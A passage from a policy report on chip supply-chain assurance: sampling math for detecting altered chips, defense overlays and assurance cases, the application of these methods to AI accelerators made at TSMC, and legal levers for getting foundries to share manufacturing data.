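If an adversary has altered 1 percent of the lot, a chip picked at random has a 99 percent chance of being sound, and the chance that *n* chips are all sound is about 0.99ⁿ. This falls below 5 percent at *n* = 299, so the laboratory needs to test about 299 chips for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one altered chip.

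Ten altered chips are much harder to find. If the laboratory inspects a fraction *f* of the lot, it misses each altered chip with probability 1 − *f* and misses all ten with probability of about (1 − *f*)¹⁰. To reduce the chance of missing all ten to 5 percent, *f* has to be about 0.259, so the program would have to destroy about 25,900 chips, more than a quarter of its purchase.

The table applies the same calculation to four attacks. It assumes that the lot came from 25 wafers with 4,000 chips each.

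| Attack | Altered chips | Inspections for a 95 percent chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| A changed mask that affects every chip | 100,000 | 1 |
| A change to one wafer | 4,000 | 74 |
| A change to 1 percent of the chips | 1,000 | 299 |
| Different dies in ten packages | 10 | About 25,900 |

The numbers give some support to the panel's priorities. A changed mask alters every chip made with it, so a perfect inspection of any one chip would find the change. Any affordable sample could easily miss a few swapped dies, which is consistent with the panel's rating of packaging as high risk.

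If factory records point to one wafer, as in the example of the 31-hour delay, the laboratory can start with chips from that wafer instead of taking 74 at random. This works only if the fab and the packager both kept track of which wafer each die came from.

Real inspections miss some alterations. If the laboratory randomly missed half of the altered chips it examined, it would need about 598 samples instead of 299 to find an alteration present in 1 percent of the lot. Even 299 samples would take a single team almost six years at one week per chip.

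Testing more samples doesn't help if the method cannot detect the change. Suppose someone adds a hidden circuit to the layout before the designers send it out. The foundry builds the chips to that layout and the laboratory compares them with the same layout, so every chip matches. The laboratory could destroy all 100,000 chips without finding anything wrong, because the hidden circuit is also in its reference. Only a check of the design itself could find it.

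Imaging more chips also won't reveal an alteration too subtle for the laboratory's equipment, such as a small change in the material of a few transistors.

If the laboratory finds no altered chips in 299 perfect inspections, the program can say with 95 percent confidence that an adversary has altered less than 1 percent of the lot. Almost 1,000 chips could still be altered. That might be tolerable in a fleet of cheap drones, but not in a small number of nuclear weapons. The calculation also doesn't measure how likely it is that anyone attacked the lot, so it cannot produce an overall assurance score.

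### Overlays

The panel's practical proposal was to let programs choose from a set of overlays on commercial processes. Coleman describes three:

- a high-integrity overlay, in which independent reviewers check data from design and manufacturing
- an export-control overlay, which keeps designs away from people who are not "US persons"
- a classified overlay, which keeps secret information from people without clearances, as the Trusted Foundry does.

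The panel expected some programs to need no overlay, because a reputable commercial supplier would be good enough. Others would need only the data checks. A program with an export-controlled or classified design would add the matching secrecy overlay to the data checks. The Trusted Foundry would therefore continue, but with an added check on integrity.

The panel also sketched three grades for integrity and three for secrecy, which a program could combine:

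| Grade | Integrity | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Normal commercial testing, as for an office laptop | Normal staff vetting and network security |
| Middle | Checks on licensed circuit blocks and wafer tests | Separate storage for the data, procedures for scrap wafers, and limits on who sees export-controlled designs |
| High | Independent experts verify the design before fabrication, and a JFAC laboratory examines finished chips | Design on a classified network, cleared staff overseeing masks and wafers, and packaging in a secure room |

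For example, a commercial FPGA in a secret radio might need high-grade integrity checks but only basic secrecy during manufacture, because the blank part contains nothing secret. A classified signal-processing chip might need high-grade protection for both integrity and secrecy. These grades are separate from JFAC's three levels of assurance.

According to the panel, the classified overlay does not require its own production line. Designers have to protect the layout while they work on it, but the fab mainly needs access controls and people to oversee them. The panel had seen very different estimates of the overlay's cost and found none credible without further analysis.

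Foundries would decide whether to sell overlays. The panel hoped that standard requirements would attract several suppliers, including some in allied countries such as Japan and Taiwan. It also wanted independent assessors to work alongside each supplier, as they already do at the Trusted Foundry, so that the government would not have to rely on the supplier's interpretation of its own data.

### Assurance cases

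A program that buys an overlay still receives many separate records, and someone has to explain why, together, they show that the chip is sound. The panel recommended assurance cases for this. An assurance case sets out a claim about a product, the argument for it, the supporting evidence and the assumptions the argument depends on. Engineers already use similar documents to argue that complex systems are safe.

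Here is a short, invented case for a radio's encryption chip. It covers only the risk that someone swapped dies at the packaging plant.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Every packaged chip in this lot contains a die that the foundry made for this order. |
| Argument | The foundry gave each die a different secret key. Only a die with the right key can answer the contractor's random question correctly, so a substitute would fail. |
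| Evidence | The foundry's list has 10,000 dies. The packager's records say that it destroyed 400. The contractor questioned all 9,600 packaged chips, and each gave the right answer for a different entry on the list. |
| Assumptions | Nobody copied the keys. Nobody can extract a key from a die. The foundry's list is genuine, and nobody tampered with the contractor's test equipment. |

A reviewer can use the case to see what to challenge. Suppose the reviewer discovers that the foundry e-mailed the list of keys to the packager. The packager could then have put copied keys into substitute dies. The 9,600 test results would be unchanged, but they would no longer support the claim. The program would have to find other evidence, such as X-ray images of the packaged dies, or accept more risk.

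The claim is also deliberately narrow, and the program needs a separate case for the design. Whether the packager really destroyed the 400 missing dies matters little to this claim but a great deal for secrecy, because someone could study any that survived.

An assurance case can look complete but have no claim about an attack its writers didn't think of, and a reviewer who only checks the listed evidence may not notice the gap. NSA's threat catalogs help because a reviewer can go through them and ask which claim covers each threat.

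Coleman also argues that contractors should have to submit a data package, but that the program office should use it to work out what risk remains instead of passing or failing it. In the example, a few missing records would be a reason to inspect more chips or keep the lot out of the most important radios, but might not be enough to reject the lot.

### How much risk to accept

The panel suggested that programs follow a British rule and reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". A program reaches that point when the next protection would require money, time or trouble far out of proportion to the risk it would remove. British safety regulators apply the rule to workplaces. In Britain's Ministry of Defence, only designated people in the chain of command may declare that a risk has reached this level and accept it.

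In the sampling example, if each chip costs $200, destroying 299 costs about $60,000 before laboratory fees. Destroying 25,900 costs about $5.2 million and leaves the program short of chips. Under the rule, the larger sample would probably be grossly disproportionate for an ordinary radio, especially if the contractor could check every chip electronically for much less. A nuclear weapons program could not ignore the risk of a handful of swapped dies, so it might decide that it had to find a cheaper way to guard against them.

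The rule is harder to apply to sabotage than to accidents. A factory owner can estimate how often a machine injures someone and weigh that against the price of a guard rail. The program can calculate the cost of another protection but has to guess at its benefit, because there is no such rate for hidden circuits and a clever adversary will attack whatever the program left unprotected.

The rule is still useful because someone has to justify stopping and take responsibility for the decision. It is also more realistic than demanding proof. The panel knew of no Defense Department program that had made chips on the principle of reducing risk regardless of cost.

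### What the department had adopted by 2026

Heidi Shyu, then the department's head of research and engineering, said in August 2023 that the review would inform the department's evolving standards, ExecutiveGov reported. Several of the panel's ideas have since become policy, but the review may not have been the cause, because the Department of Defense (2023) had already presented a plan in January to use trusted suppliers when available and "alternative methods when needed".

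| Recommendation | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Combine accreditation and data | Adopted in 2025, but accredited suppliers still come first for custom chips |
| Replace the confusing terms with a single new one | Partly adopted: the department now uses "evidence-based assurance" instead of the panel's term |
| Publish guidance in stages | Under way, with the first ASIC guide out in August 2026 |
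| Build standards around assurance cases | Partly adopted: programs must justify a claim with evidence, but the 2025 instruction does not mention assurance cases |
| Include catalog parts in the guidance | No NSA guide for them |
| Create an executive agent and a standards board | Neither appears in the 2025 instruction |
| Fund the work adequately | The budget request for the main research program fell sharply for 2027 |

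The panel had proposed the name Microelectronics Assurance for National and Economic Security (MANES) to cover both approaches. The term "evidence-based assurance" was already in use, since an Air Force official had used a similar phrase in a briefing to the panel.

The new term also covers accreditation. The Department of Defense's 2025 instruction defines accredited suppliers as those that DMEA has found trustworthy through "evidence-based assurance of the integrity of the associated people and processes". Accreditation and factory data therefore no longer appear as competing ways to establish trust.

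The Department of Defense did not keep the "equal to or greater" test in this instruction, so a program can use data without first proving that doing so protects chips as well as accreditation does. In practice, though, accreditation kept its privileged position, because the department kept the rule on accredited suppliers for custom chips when it reissued its older instruction in February 2024, six months after the review.

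NSA's 2026 guidance for ASICs also puts accredited suppliers first, according to Rambus, but it covers the stages before and after fabrication too, as the panel wanted.

The biggest gap between the panel's proposal and the 2025 instruction is in who runs the system. The panel wanted an executive agent, based in one of the military services, to connect programs with suitable suppliers, assess their plans and keep the data in one place. A separate board led by NSA would write the standards. The 2025 instruction instead divides the work between DMEA, the research office and the services, and each service writes its own plans for applying it. Two services could therefore review the same assurance case and disagree about whether the chip is good enough.

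## Applying the method to an AI accelerator made at TSMC

Companies train and run frontier models, the most capable AI models, on accelerators, which are chips that do huge numbers of calculations in parallel. Companies that buy accelerators have reason to fear hidden circuits and swapped dies, as weapons programs do. But *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) points out that they cannot use the Trusted Foundry program unless they are working for the government. Access would not help much anyway, because the newest accredited process, at 12 nm, is generations behind the ones current accelerators use.

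Suppose an American AI company orders 100,000 accelerators to train and serve its models. It chooses Nvidia's GB300, a module that holds two accelerators and a general-purpose processor called Grace. Each accelerator package contains eight stacks of memory and two large processing dies, which have 208 billion transistors in total. Nvidia's next design, Rubin, has 336 billion, according to Mujtaba (2026), in *NVIDIA Rubin GPUs Bring 10x Increase in Agentic AI Performance Versus Blackwell*. The GB300 is a better test case than Rubin because TSMC has begun making its dies in Arizona as well as Taiwan.

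Google designs its own accelerator, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, classes the TPU as an ASIC. For Google, a TPU is close to a defense ASIC, because Google writes the specification and controls the design. The GB300 is a COTS part, which Nvidia sells to anyone the law allows. The department's RAMP pilot tested its data requirements only on custom chips, so it is not a direct precedent for the GB300's buyer. A company that rents TPUs from Google is in much the same position as that buyer.

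### Who makes each part

Nvidia and Google do not publish full supplier lists, so the table gives the usual arrangements.

| Step | Nvidia GB300 | Google TPU |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, in the United States, Israel and elsewhere | Google, in the United States, with partners such as Broadcom |
| Licensed circuits | Processor cores from Arm, a British company, in Grace | Broadcom's circuits for fast links between chips |
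| Masks | TSMC, mainly in Taiwan | TSMC, mainly in Taiwan |
| Wafers | TSMC, in Taiwan and Arizona | TSMC, mainly in Taiwan |
| Memory | SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea; Micron, an American company, in Taiwan and Japan | The same few companies |
| Packaging and testing | TSMC and other companies, mainly in Taiwan | TSMC and other companies, mainly in Taiwan |
| Firmware | Nvidia, with additions by server makers | Google |
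| Servers | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron and others, in Taiwan, Mexico and the United States | Contract manufacturers working to Google's design, in Asia and North America |

The order contains 200,000 processing dies and 800,000 memory stacks. A stack typically has 12 memory dies on top of a base die, so the memory adds more than 10 million dies. The buyer will probably know least about the dies in these stacks because it has no contract with the companies that make them. The servers also depend on smaller parts. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, warns that AI data centers still rely on some components from China.

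### Arizona wafers and Taiwanese packages

TSMC's first fab in Phoenix, Arizona, has made 4 nm chips in high volume since late 2024, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). *TSMC Arizona now produces Nvidia's next-gen Blackwell chips for AI, supercomputers* (Marquez, 2025) reported that by October 2025 the fab was increasing production of wafers for Blackwell, the family that includes the GB300. The first GB300 dies from Arizona followed in July 2026.

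*NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* (Saleem, 2026) reported that TSMC still had to fly these dies to Taiwan for packaging. TSMC started early construction of its first Arizona packaging plant in 2026 but has not said when it will open or which chips it will handle. Intel already does advanced packaging in New Mexico, but Nvidia designed the GB300 for TSMC's method, so switching to Intel's would require new engineering and testing.

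The rest of the Phoenix site is at various stages:

| Plant | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| First fab | Making 4 nm chips in high volume |
| Second fab | Building complete; 3 nm production planned for the second half of 2027 |
| Third fab | 2 nm-class production planned by the end of the decade |
| Fourth fab | Early construction |
| Fifth fab | Construction began on December 4, 2026; no production date |
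| First packaging plant | Early construction; no production date |

*TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that TSMC would start moving equipment into its second Arizona fab in the fourth quarter of 2026. TSMC plans to spend $265 billion in Arizona. According to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional $100 billion investment in Arizona*, about 30 percent of the company's capacity at 2 nm and below will be in Arizona once it finishes the fabs it announced before July 2026.

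For now, the Arizona fab does little for the GB300's availability, because its dies could not be packaged during a blockade of Taiwan. Making the dies in Arizona also means they travel a long way and change hands more often before packaging. Coleman's panel rated wafer fabrication, which TSMC moved to the United States first, among the safest stages and packaging among the riskiest.

### Choosing a level of assurance

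NSA wrote its three levels of assurance for custom chips in defense systems. A private buyer using them would have to choose its own level, based on what the accelerators are for.

**LoA1** fits a company that only serves a chatbot to the public. NSA places a system in LoA1 when other capabilities can take over in real time. If a hidden circuit shut down the company's data center, the company might lose a lot of money, but the armed forces would keep operating and customers could switch to a competitor, perhaps within minutes.

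**LoA2** fits a company whose model is very good at finding software flaws and helps government agencies defend their networks. An adversary who got a hidden circuit into the accelerators might steal the model's weights (the numbers that store what it learned in training) and use the model to attack those networks. The harm would be serious, but the agencies could switch to another company's model. The levels of assurance concern integrity, but they still apply to this theft because a chip that secretly copies weights is doing something its designers did not intend.

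**LoA3** fits a company whose models do most of its AI research and also run in many weapons and command systems. A flaw that an adversary planted during training might pass into later models and then into all these systems. That is close to NSA's description of a failure that spreads across the military and stops essential capabilities.

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft mainly for a laboratory that is close to automating its AI research. They assume an adversary with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Over three years, that is 3,000 person-years of work, 60 times NSA's upper limit for an LoA2 attack. But a laboratory with no military users would not meet NSA's conditions for LoA3, even if losing its research would be a disaster for the country. NSA's criteria are a poor guide for this case because they measure harm largely by its effect on military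 operations.

Planting a useful flaw in a model by altering chips would also be hard, because training spreads the work over thousands of accelerators and the saboteur would have to predict years in advance how a future model would use them. Stealing weights or stopping the machines seems much easier. For a buyer that trains and serves frontier models, LoA2 is a reasonable starting point, and LoA3 makes sense if the military comes to depend on those models.

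Under NSA's procedure, the buyer next rates each component. Losing one accelerator is negligible, since Guo and Tomlinson report that hardware in large AI data centers fails daily, and sometimes hourly. But a hidden function in the shared design could affect all 100,000 accelerators at once, so the buyer should rate the design rather than the individual chip.

Each server also has a baseboard management controller, a small processor that works independently of the operating system and lets administrators restart the machine and update its firmware remotely. Like the power-distribution component that NSA warns about, it performs a minor function but can interfere with the most important chips, so it needs the same level of assurance as the accelerators.

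The buyer then has no further guidance to follow. In 2022 NSA listed guides for commercial parts at all three levels of assurance as "available and anticipated", but its November 2026 list contained none of them. Google could use the LoA1 guide for ASICs, but there is no published ASIC guide for LoA2.

### What evidence exists and who can see it

Most of the evidence RAMP collected should also exist for the GB300, because chipmakers record it for their own purposes. The table shows who probably holds it under ordinary commercial terms.

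| Stage | Evidence | What the GB300's buyer can see | What Google can see for its TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Code, test results, comparison of code and layout | Nvidia's published documents | Almost everything except some partners' circuits |
| Masks and wafers | Mask records, machine settings, wafer counts | Nothing | What TSMC agrees to share, perhaps through Broadcom |
| Memory | Test results, production records | Nothing | Some test results |
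| Packaging and testing | Which dies went into each package, test results, scrap records | Little beyond serial numbers | What the contracts require |
| Firmware | Digital signatures, reports from the running chip | Checks on every accelerator | Everything, since Google writes it |
| Servers | Parts lists, shipping records, firmware versions | What the contract requires | What the contract requires |

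At the design stage, which Coleman's panel rated high risk, the GB300's buyer sees only what Nvidia publishes. Nvidia's design is its most valuable property, and it has little reason to show the code to a customer that might be designing a rival chip. Nvidia might accept a review by an independent laboratory that reports only its conclusions. The buyer could at least ask for one, because the order, at perhaps $40,000 per accelerator, would be worth $4 billion, far more than most defense programs spend on chips.

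The factory records may be easier to interpret than a defense chip's. If each wafer yields 50 good dies, the order needs 4,000 wafers, or 160 lots of 25. An analyst could easily compare lots to see whether one had waited unusually long or gone through different machine settings, whereas a defense program with a single lot has no others of its own to compare it with. The method should also work best in modern, automated plants like TSMC's.

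Coleman warned that the method depends on whether domestic and foreign foundries will provide their data. In RAMP, Intel and GlobalFoundries agreed to do so for a government project. TSMC took no part, so the pilot did not show whether it would provide data for a customer's customer. Nvidia would also have to agree, because the records could reveal its yields and costs.

The buyer has much better evidence about firmware. Each accelerator contains a secret key and a certificate from Nvidia. When the buyer's equipment sends the accelerator a random number, the accelerator returns a reply, signed with the key, that identifies the firmware it started with. This procedure, called attestation, can expose counterfeits and altered firmware. The buyer can repeat it on all 100,000 accelerators without damaging any.

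A genuine key does not prove that the circuits around it are sound. Attestation also depends on whoever loads the keys and on Nvidia's security. In 2022 the extortion group Lapsus$ stole files from Nvidia, including software-signing certificates that criminals then used to sign malware. Those certificates did not control accelerator firmware, but the theft shows that even a large chip company can lose signing material.

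Thiergart and colleagues also find gaps in Blackwell itself. An accelerator must hide its memory from the host (the ordinary processor and software that send it work) because an intruder may control the host. Blackwell's protection depends partly on a secure area in the host's own processor. Nvidia also excludes physical attacks from the threats it designs against, so attestation offers limited protection against a technician with tools and time.

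### Which defense methods carry over

Custody records would also work well for an AI accelerator. The buyer could require the server maker to log every package it received, installed or scrapped, and compare the log with Nvidia's list of serial numbers. For dies made in Arizona, TSMC could extend the record to cover the path from wafer to finished package, including the flight to Taiwan, where the number of dies that arrived should match the number that left Phoenix.

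Inspecting samples only partly works for an AI accelerator. A laboratory that takes one apart needs the original layout for comparison, and only Nvidia and its manufacturers have the layout of the GB300's accelerator. Without it, the laboratory could compare several samples with one another. This might expose a swapped die, but it would miss a change to the design or the masks, which would appear in every sample. Google has the layout of its TPU and could make the full comparison. Even with the layout, inspecting the GB300's accelerator would be very difficult, because it has ten times as many transistors as the largest chip that defense witnesses described to Congress in 2015.

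Relying on cleared staff would not work for the GB300, because most of the people who make it are not American citizens and could not get a US clearance. Coleman's panel thought that controls based on cleared people at the most advanced fabs would be costly and "add little value" anyway, because machines do most of the work. Under NSA's rule on foreign-owned suppliers, TSMC counts as easy for an adversary to access, but the panel considered modern fabs among the hardest targets.

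The military GPS receiver program got permission to use a commercial foundry partly by withholding the chip's secret functions from the foundry and adding them after manufacture. An AI company gets some of this protection automatically, because the foundry never sees the model. But the accelerator has to hold the weights unencrypted while it calculates with them, so the method doesn't protect them from a circuit that someone hid in the chip years earlier.

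### Checking 100,000 chips

A large order gives an adversary more chances to tamper. The buyer cannot X-ray 10 million memory dies, and the few hundred samples it might destroy would probably miss a handful of swapped packages. Destroying 299 accelerators, the number needed to find a change in 1 percent of the order, would cost about $12 million, or 0.3 percent of the price, but the laboratory time would be a bigger obstacle.

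A mass-produced chip has the advantage that many buyers can share the cost of examining its design. If a thorough review of the GB300 cost $50 million, this buyer would pay $500 per accelerator to fund it alone, but only $10 if Nvidia sold five million and spread the cost over all of them. A defense ASIC made in a run of a few thousand couldn't spread the cost so widely.

The drawback is that an adversary also needs to alter only one design to reach every buyer. Anonymity protects an accelerator less than it protects a memory chip in a missile, because a saboteur can be fairly sure that almost any top-end accelerator will end up in a valuable data center.

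A buyer with many identical chips can also use them to check one another. Suppose an altered accelerator produces one wrong result a day, and the buyer repeats a random 1 percent of all calculations on a different accelerator. The chance of catching an error is 1 percent each day and about 95 percent over 299 days. With ten altered accelerators, the buyer has about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one within 30 days. To have the same chance of finding one of the ten by random inspection, the buyer would have to destroy about 25,900 accelerators.

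This uses about 1 percent of the buyer's computing power, and it works only if the two accelerators should give exactly the same answer. It finds nothing if both have the same altered design and make the same mistake. It also doesn't reveal a circuit that leaks data or shuts the chip down when it receives a signal.

The buyer would also have to tell sabotage from ordinary faults. Guo and Tomlinson describe silent data corruption, in which a processor gives a wrong answer without warning, and report that many defective chips pass current factory tests. Google looks for such chips with software checks and hardware screening. Operators would probably remove an altered chip even if, as a saboteur might hope, they mistook it for an ordinary defective one.

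### Known compromises and feared ones

No one has publicly confirmed a case of an adversary hiding a circuit in a commercial AI accelerator. Guo and Tomlinson write that states and other attackers target accelerators, servers and network equipment to install back doors, but they give no example. They do describe several attacks on software. In December 2022 attackers planted a malicious component called torchtriton in the supply chain of PyTorch, a widely used set of tools for building AI models. In 2024 a criminal group called NullBulge poisoned code on the sharing sites Hugging Face and GitHub.

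Attackers have also exploited firmware. Cyber Security News, in an article that promotes a security vendor, reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA has added CVE-2024-54085 to its list of exploited flaws. The flaw lets an intruder bypass the login on some baseboard management controllers. It was a programming mistake, so it does not show that anyone tampered with the supply chain, but an intruder could use it to do much of what a malicious chip could do.

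Researchers have shown that an attacker can also flip bits in memory by repeatedly reading or writing neighboring rows. On some graphics chips, this made AI models much less accurate. The attack exploits a weakness in normal memory, so a buyer could be vulnerable even if every chip matched its design.

The lack of known hardware cases is only weak evidence that there are none, because few people take accelerators apart to look. Still, an attacker who can steal weights through a software flaw has little reason to spend years getting a circuit into a chip. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists supply chain attacks alongside wiretaps, break-ins and digital access to isolated networks. A buyer should probably update its management controllers before paying a laboratory to photograph transistors.

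### What AI security researchers recommend

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, introduced five security levels for AI developers, SL1 to SL5. The highest, SL5, should plausibly stop top-priority operations by the most capable states. These levels describe a whole organization's security, so they do not translate directly into NSA's three levels for chips.

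The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project that includes security staff from AI laboratories, published its draft standard in March 2026. Thiergart and colleagues recommend that buyers:

- write security features into accelerator contracts, including attestation, encrypted links between accelerators, and memory that the host cannot read
- raise these requirements while the chip company is still designing the chip, since it cannot add them after tapeout
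- test a sample before accepting delivery, to check that these features work and that the accelerator refuses unsigned firmware
- inspect critical hardware before its first use and at intervals afterward, with X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests
- keep lists of approved suppliers, and pass security requirements down to subcontractors.

These measures resemble parts of NSA's guidance, but the sample test has a narrower purpose than the inspections in defense programs. It can show that a security feature works but not that the chip has no hidden function. The draft acknowledges that an attacker who alters a chip during manufacture can bypass every other protection. It asks chip companies to use anti-tamper technology during design and manufacturing, but its supply chain section does not ask for the factory's process data. For most other hardware questions, the draft refers buyers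 to NIST's general guide to supply chain risk.

Timing is another problem. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, but says new hardware security features take years to develop. It lists the availability of suitable accelerators by then as an open question. It is too late for a GB300 buyer to influence that chip's design, but Google can change its next TPU.

Government work has only begun to cover chip provenance. Guo and Tomlinson include the supply chain among the threats but leave it mostly to a separate NIST project. The agenda for a July 2026 NIST workshop included talks on the SL5 draft and on a RAND standard for SL3 (NIST, 2026). IAPS recommends that the government map the Chinese components in AI data centers and then reduce its dependence on them, and that DARPA create two posts to manage research on AI hardware security.

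RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that someone can give away an important research method in a brief conversation. Secure accelerators would not prevent that kind of leak.

Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping the weights on an isolated network and physically limiting how fast data can leave the area where the accelerators run. This may be the draft's most useful protection against a bad chip. A hidden circuit could still copy the weights, but if the model took up 2 terabytes and the link carried 100 kilobytes a second, sending them out would take more than seven months, even with no other traffic. The draft does not yet set a limit.

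This would protect the weights without requiring proof that the accelerators are sound, but it would not stop a circuit that shuts them down on a set date. It suits training and internal research better than a public service, because the draft's isolated network has no outside connections. The buyer in this example also wants to serve customers, so it would have to run copies of its models on accelerators outside that network, with weaker protection against the same hidden circuit.

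## Getting foundries and chip designers to supply the evidence

TSMC, Nvidia and their suppliers hold most of the records that would help a buyer judge an AI accelerator. No federal law requires them to show these records to a private customer, and they have good reasons not to volunteer them.

### Why chipmakers would refuse

A foundry's machine settings reveal how its process works, and Coleman describes each manufacturer's process as proprietary and "highly guarded". TSMC now has an extra reason to keep its settings from American officials, because the US government owns part of its competitor Intel. The government received 9.9 percent of Intel's shares in 2025, according to GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026).

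Comparing lots may also mean looking at the records of other customers, such as Apple or AMD. TSMC promises those companies confidentiality, and someone who could watch lots move through the fab might work out how many chips a rival had ordered.

Nvidia licenses circuit blocks and design software from other companies, on terms that may prevent it from sharing material. Similar terms held up data in the Defense Department's GPS and RAMP projects. Sharing records also creates legal risk. If a hidden circuit were discovered years later, lawyers could search the shared records for an odd delay that the foundry had noticed and ignored.

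### Who has the bargaining power

TSMC's revenue in 2025 was about $120 billion, and Nvidia's in the year to January 2026 was more than $200 billion. Large cloud companies provide roughly half of Nvidia's data-center sales. The table compares rough purchase volumes with these figures. It uses the earlier example of an AI company that orders 100,000 accelerators, and assumes each of the 4,000 wafers costs $20,000.

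| Buyer | Spending in a year | Share of the seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense, if it spent the whole of its GlobalFoundries ceiling at TSMC instead | $310 million | About 0.3 percent of TSMC's |
| The AI company, paying Nvidia | $4 billion | About 2 percent of Nvidia's |
| The same order, counting only what Nvidia pays TSMC for wafers | $80 million | Less than 0.1 percent of TSMC's |
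| Large cloud companies together, paying Nvidia | Nearly $100 billion | Nearly half of Nvidia's |

The department depends on TSMC more than the table suggests, because TSMC makes many of the commercial FPGAs and processors in weapons. But the department buys those parts from chip companies, so TSMC does not see it as a customer.

The AI company has little direct influence over TSMC. It would do better to press Nvidia, one of TSMC's largest customers, which can press TSMC in turn. The big cloud companies are in the strongest position, especially Google and Amazon, which also design their own accelerators and can put data terms into the manufacturing contracts.

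A buyer that cannot go elsewhere has only limited bargaining power, even with a huge order. TSMC makes nearly all the leading accelerators, including those that compete with Nvidia's. While accelerators are scarce, a buyer that makes awkward demands may get its chips later than a rival that doesn't. Several cloud companies asking for the same terms would be harder to refuse, though they would probably want to work through a standards body to avoid antitrust trouble.

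### Section 224 and the missing standards

The government can also use the law. The broadest provision, section 224 of the 2020 defense act (U.S. Congress, *Public Law 116–92*, 2019), required the Defense Department to set supply chain security standards by January 2021. Every chip or chip service the department has bought since January 1, 2023 must meet them. The standards must cover where a company makes its chips, who owns it, who works there, who has access at each stage from design to distribution, and how reliable the supply chain is.

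Congress asked the department for standards that commercial industry and allied governments could also adopt, rather than another military specification. It told the department to consult chip suppliers and insurers, and it wanted suppliers to be able to sell commercial products from the same production lines. An AI company could have written such standards directly into its contracts.

The Department of Defense missed the deadline, and in 2022 its documents were still drafts or plans. It planned to use commercial standards where it could and write guidance to fill the gaps. NSA's guides have since provided some of that guidance, but not for catalog parts, so it is unclear what standard a catalog part such as the GB300 would have to meet if the department bought it now.

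The act also lets the department buy a chip that does not meet the standards if no conforming chip is available or if the conforming ones are prohibitively expensive. Because nobody else makes the chip, TSMC could refuse to supply any evidence and still keep the order.

Section 224 was still in *Title 10* of the U.S. Code in August 2025. Congress repealed or adjusted 75 sections of older law that December, in the 2026 defense act, to simplify defense purchasing, according to Briefing Papers' *A Comprehensive Review Of The Fiscal Year 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. Section 224 may be one of them, so anyone planning to rely on it would need to check that it is still in force.

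A circuit-board law that CustomsMobile reproduces requires compliance with section 224 and gives contractors the option of tracing components by methods based on commercial best practice, if these meet or exceed the department's standards. Officials could accept a commercial certificate for accelerators on the same basis, once they had a standard to compare it with.

### The ban on certain Chinese chips

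Starting December 23, 2027, Section 5949 of the 2023 defense act bars federal agencies from buying electronics that contain chips from certain Chinese companies, including the foundry SMIC and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. The FAR Council, the group of agencies that writes federal purchasing rules, proposed the detailed terms in February 2026 in *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026).

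Under the proposal, a seller would make a "reasonable inquiry" into where its chips came from and certify the result. A seller that later suspected it had delivered a banned chip would have to report this within 72 hours, although the act would allow up to 60 days. Prime contractors would pass the terms down to their subcontractors. The proposal covers off-the-shelf products and even the smallest purchases, but gives commercial products with no alternative source an extra year.

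A company selling AI servers to the government would therefore have to trace both the accelerator and the small chips around it. This could produce new information, since country of origin was the only item that companies in the RAMP pilot did not already record. But the certificate would show only who made a chip, so an accelerator with a hidden circuit would pass if it came from an approved fab.

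The proposal would address one reason for keeping quiet by protecting a contractor from civil liability if it promptly reports a banned chip in equipment someone else made. If the contractor made the equipment, it would also have to show a thorough effort to find and remove such chips. A law on assurance data could give a foundry the same protection when it reports an unexplained delay.

Private buyers might benefit indirectly. Some chip companies with federal contracts would have to tell their non-government customers about banned chips in their products. The Commerce Department is also considering a website that lists suppliers who have certified their products, and contractors could rely on an entry unless they had reason to doubt it. According to King & Spalding's *FY 2026 NDAA Domestic Sourcing Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity and Acquisition Reforms*, the 2026 defense act requires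 a similar site by January 1, 2027, where suppliers can volunteer statements about their sourcing.

### Conditions on CHIPS Act money

The CHIPS Act gave the government a chance to bargain with companies that wanted subsidies. In 2023, Coleman's panel recommended that the government use the subsidies to get access to manufacturing data and to encourage foundries to offer overlays.

By July 2026, the Commerce Department had awarded about $31.7 billion to 24 companies for 49 projects. GAO reports that Commerce considered supply chain security when choosing projects and counted participation in the Trusted Foundry program in a company's favor. But the payments depend on milestones such as finishing a building, installing equipment and reaching a level of production. GAO mentions no milestone that requires a company to share manufacturing records.

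Commerce has also dropped conditions it had set. In August 2025 it removed Intel's remaining milestones as part of the deal for shares. It then treated all six of Intel's projects as complete because Intel had spent enough on them. Commerce no longer requires progress reports on the old milestones.

TSMC would have to agree to any new data terms in its award. Commerce awarded it $6.6 billion in 2024, about 2.5 percent of the $265 billion TSMC plans to spend in Arizona, so threatening to withhold the unpaid part of the award would put little pressure on the company.

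The law behind the subsidies also set up a national chip research center, whose required subjects include "metrology for security and supply chain verification". Better measurements could reduce how much evidence a buyer needs from the foundry. Commerce canceled the center's $7.4 billion award in 2025 and now plans to run the center itself. The law requires Commerce to work with the Defense Department on this, but by May 2026 the two departments had not yet discussed it.

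Another provision of the U.S. Code, which may suit AI buyers better, allows companies that buy large quantities of chips to invest in consortia that make chips for defense. These consortia must be able to supply parts that meet the section 224 standards. A cloud company that helped pay for a consortium's plant could ask for data terms as an investor before the plant opens, when it would have more influence than a customer has afterward.

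### The AI security rules in the 2026 act

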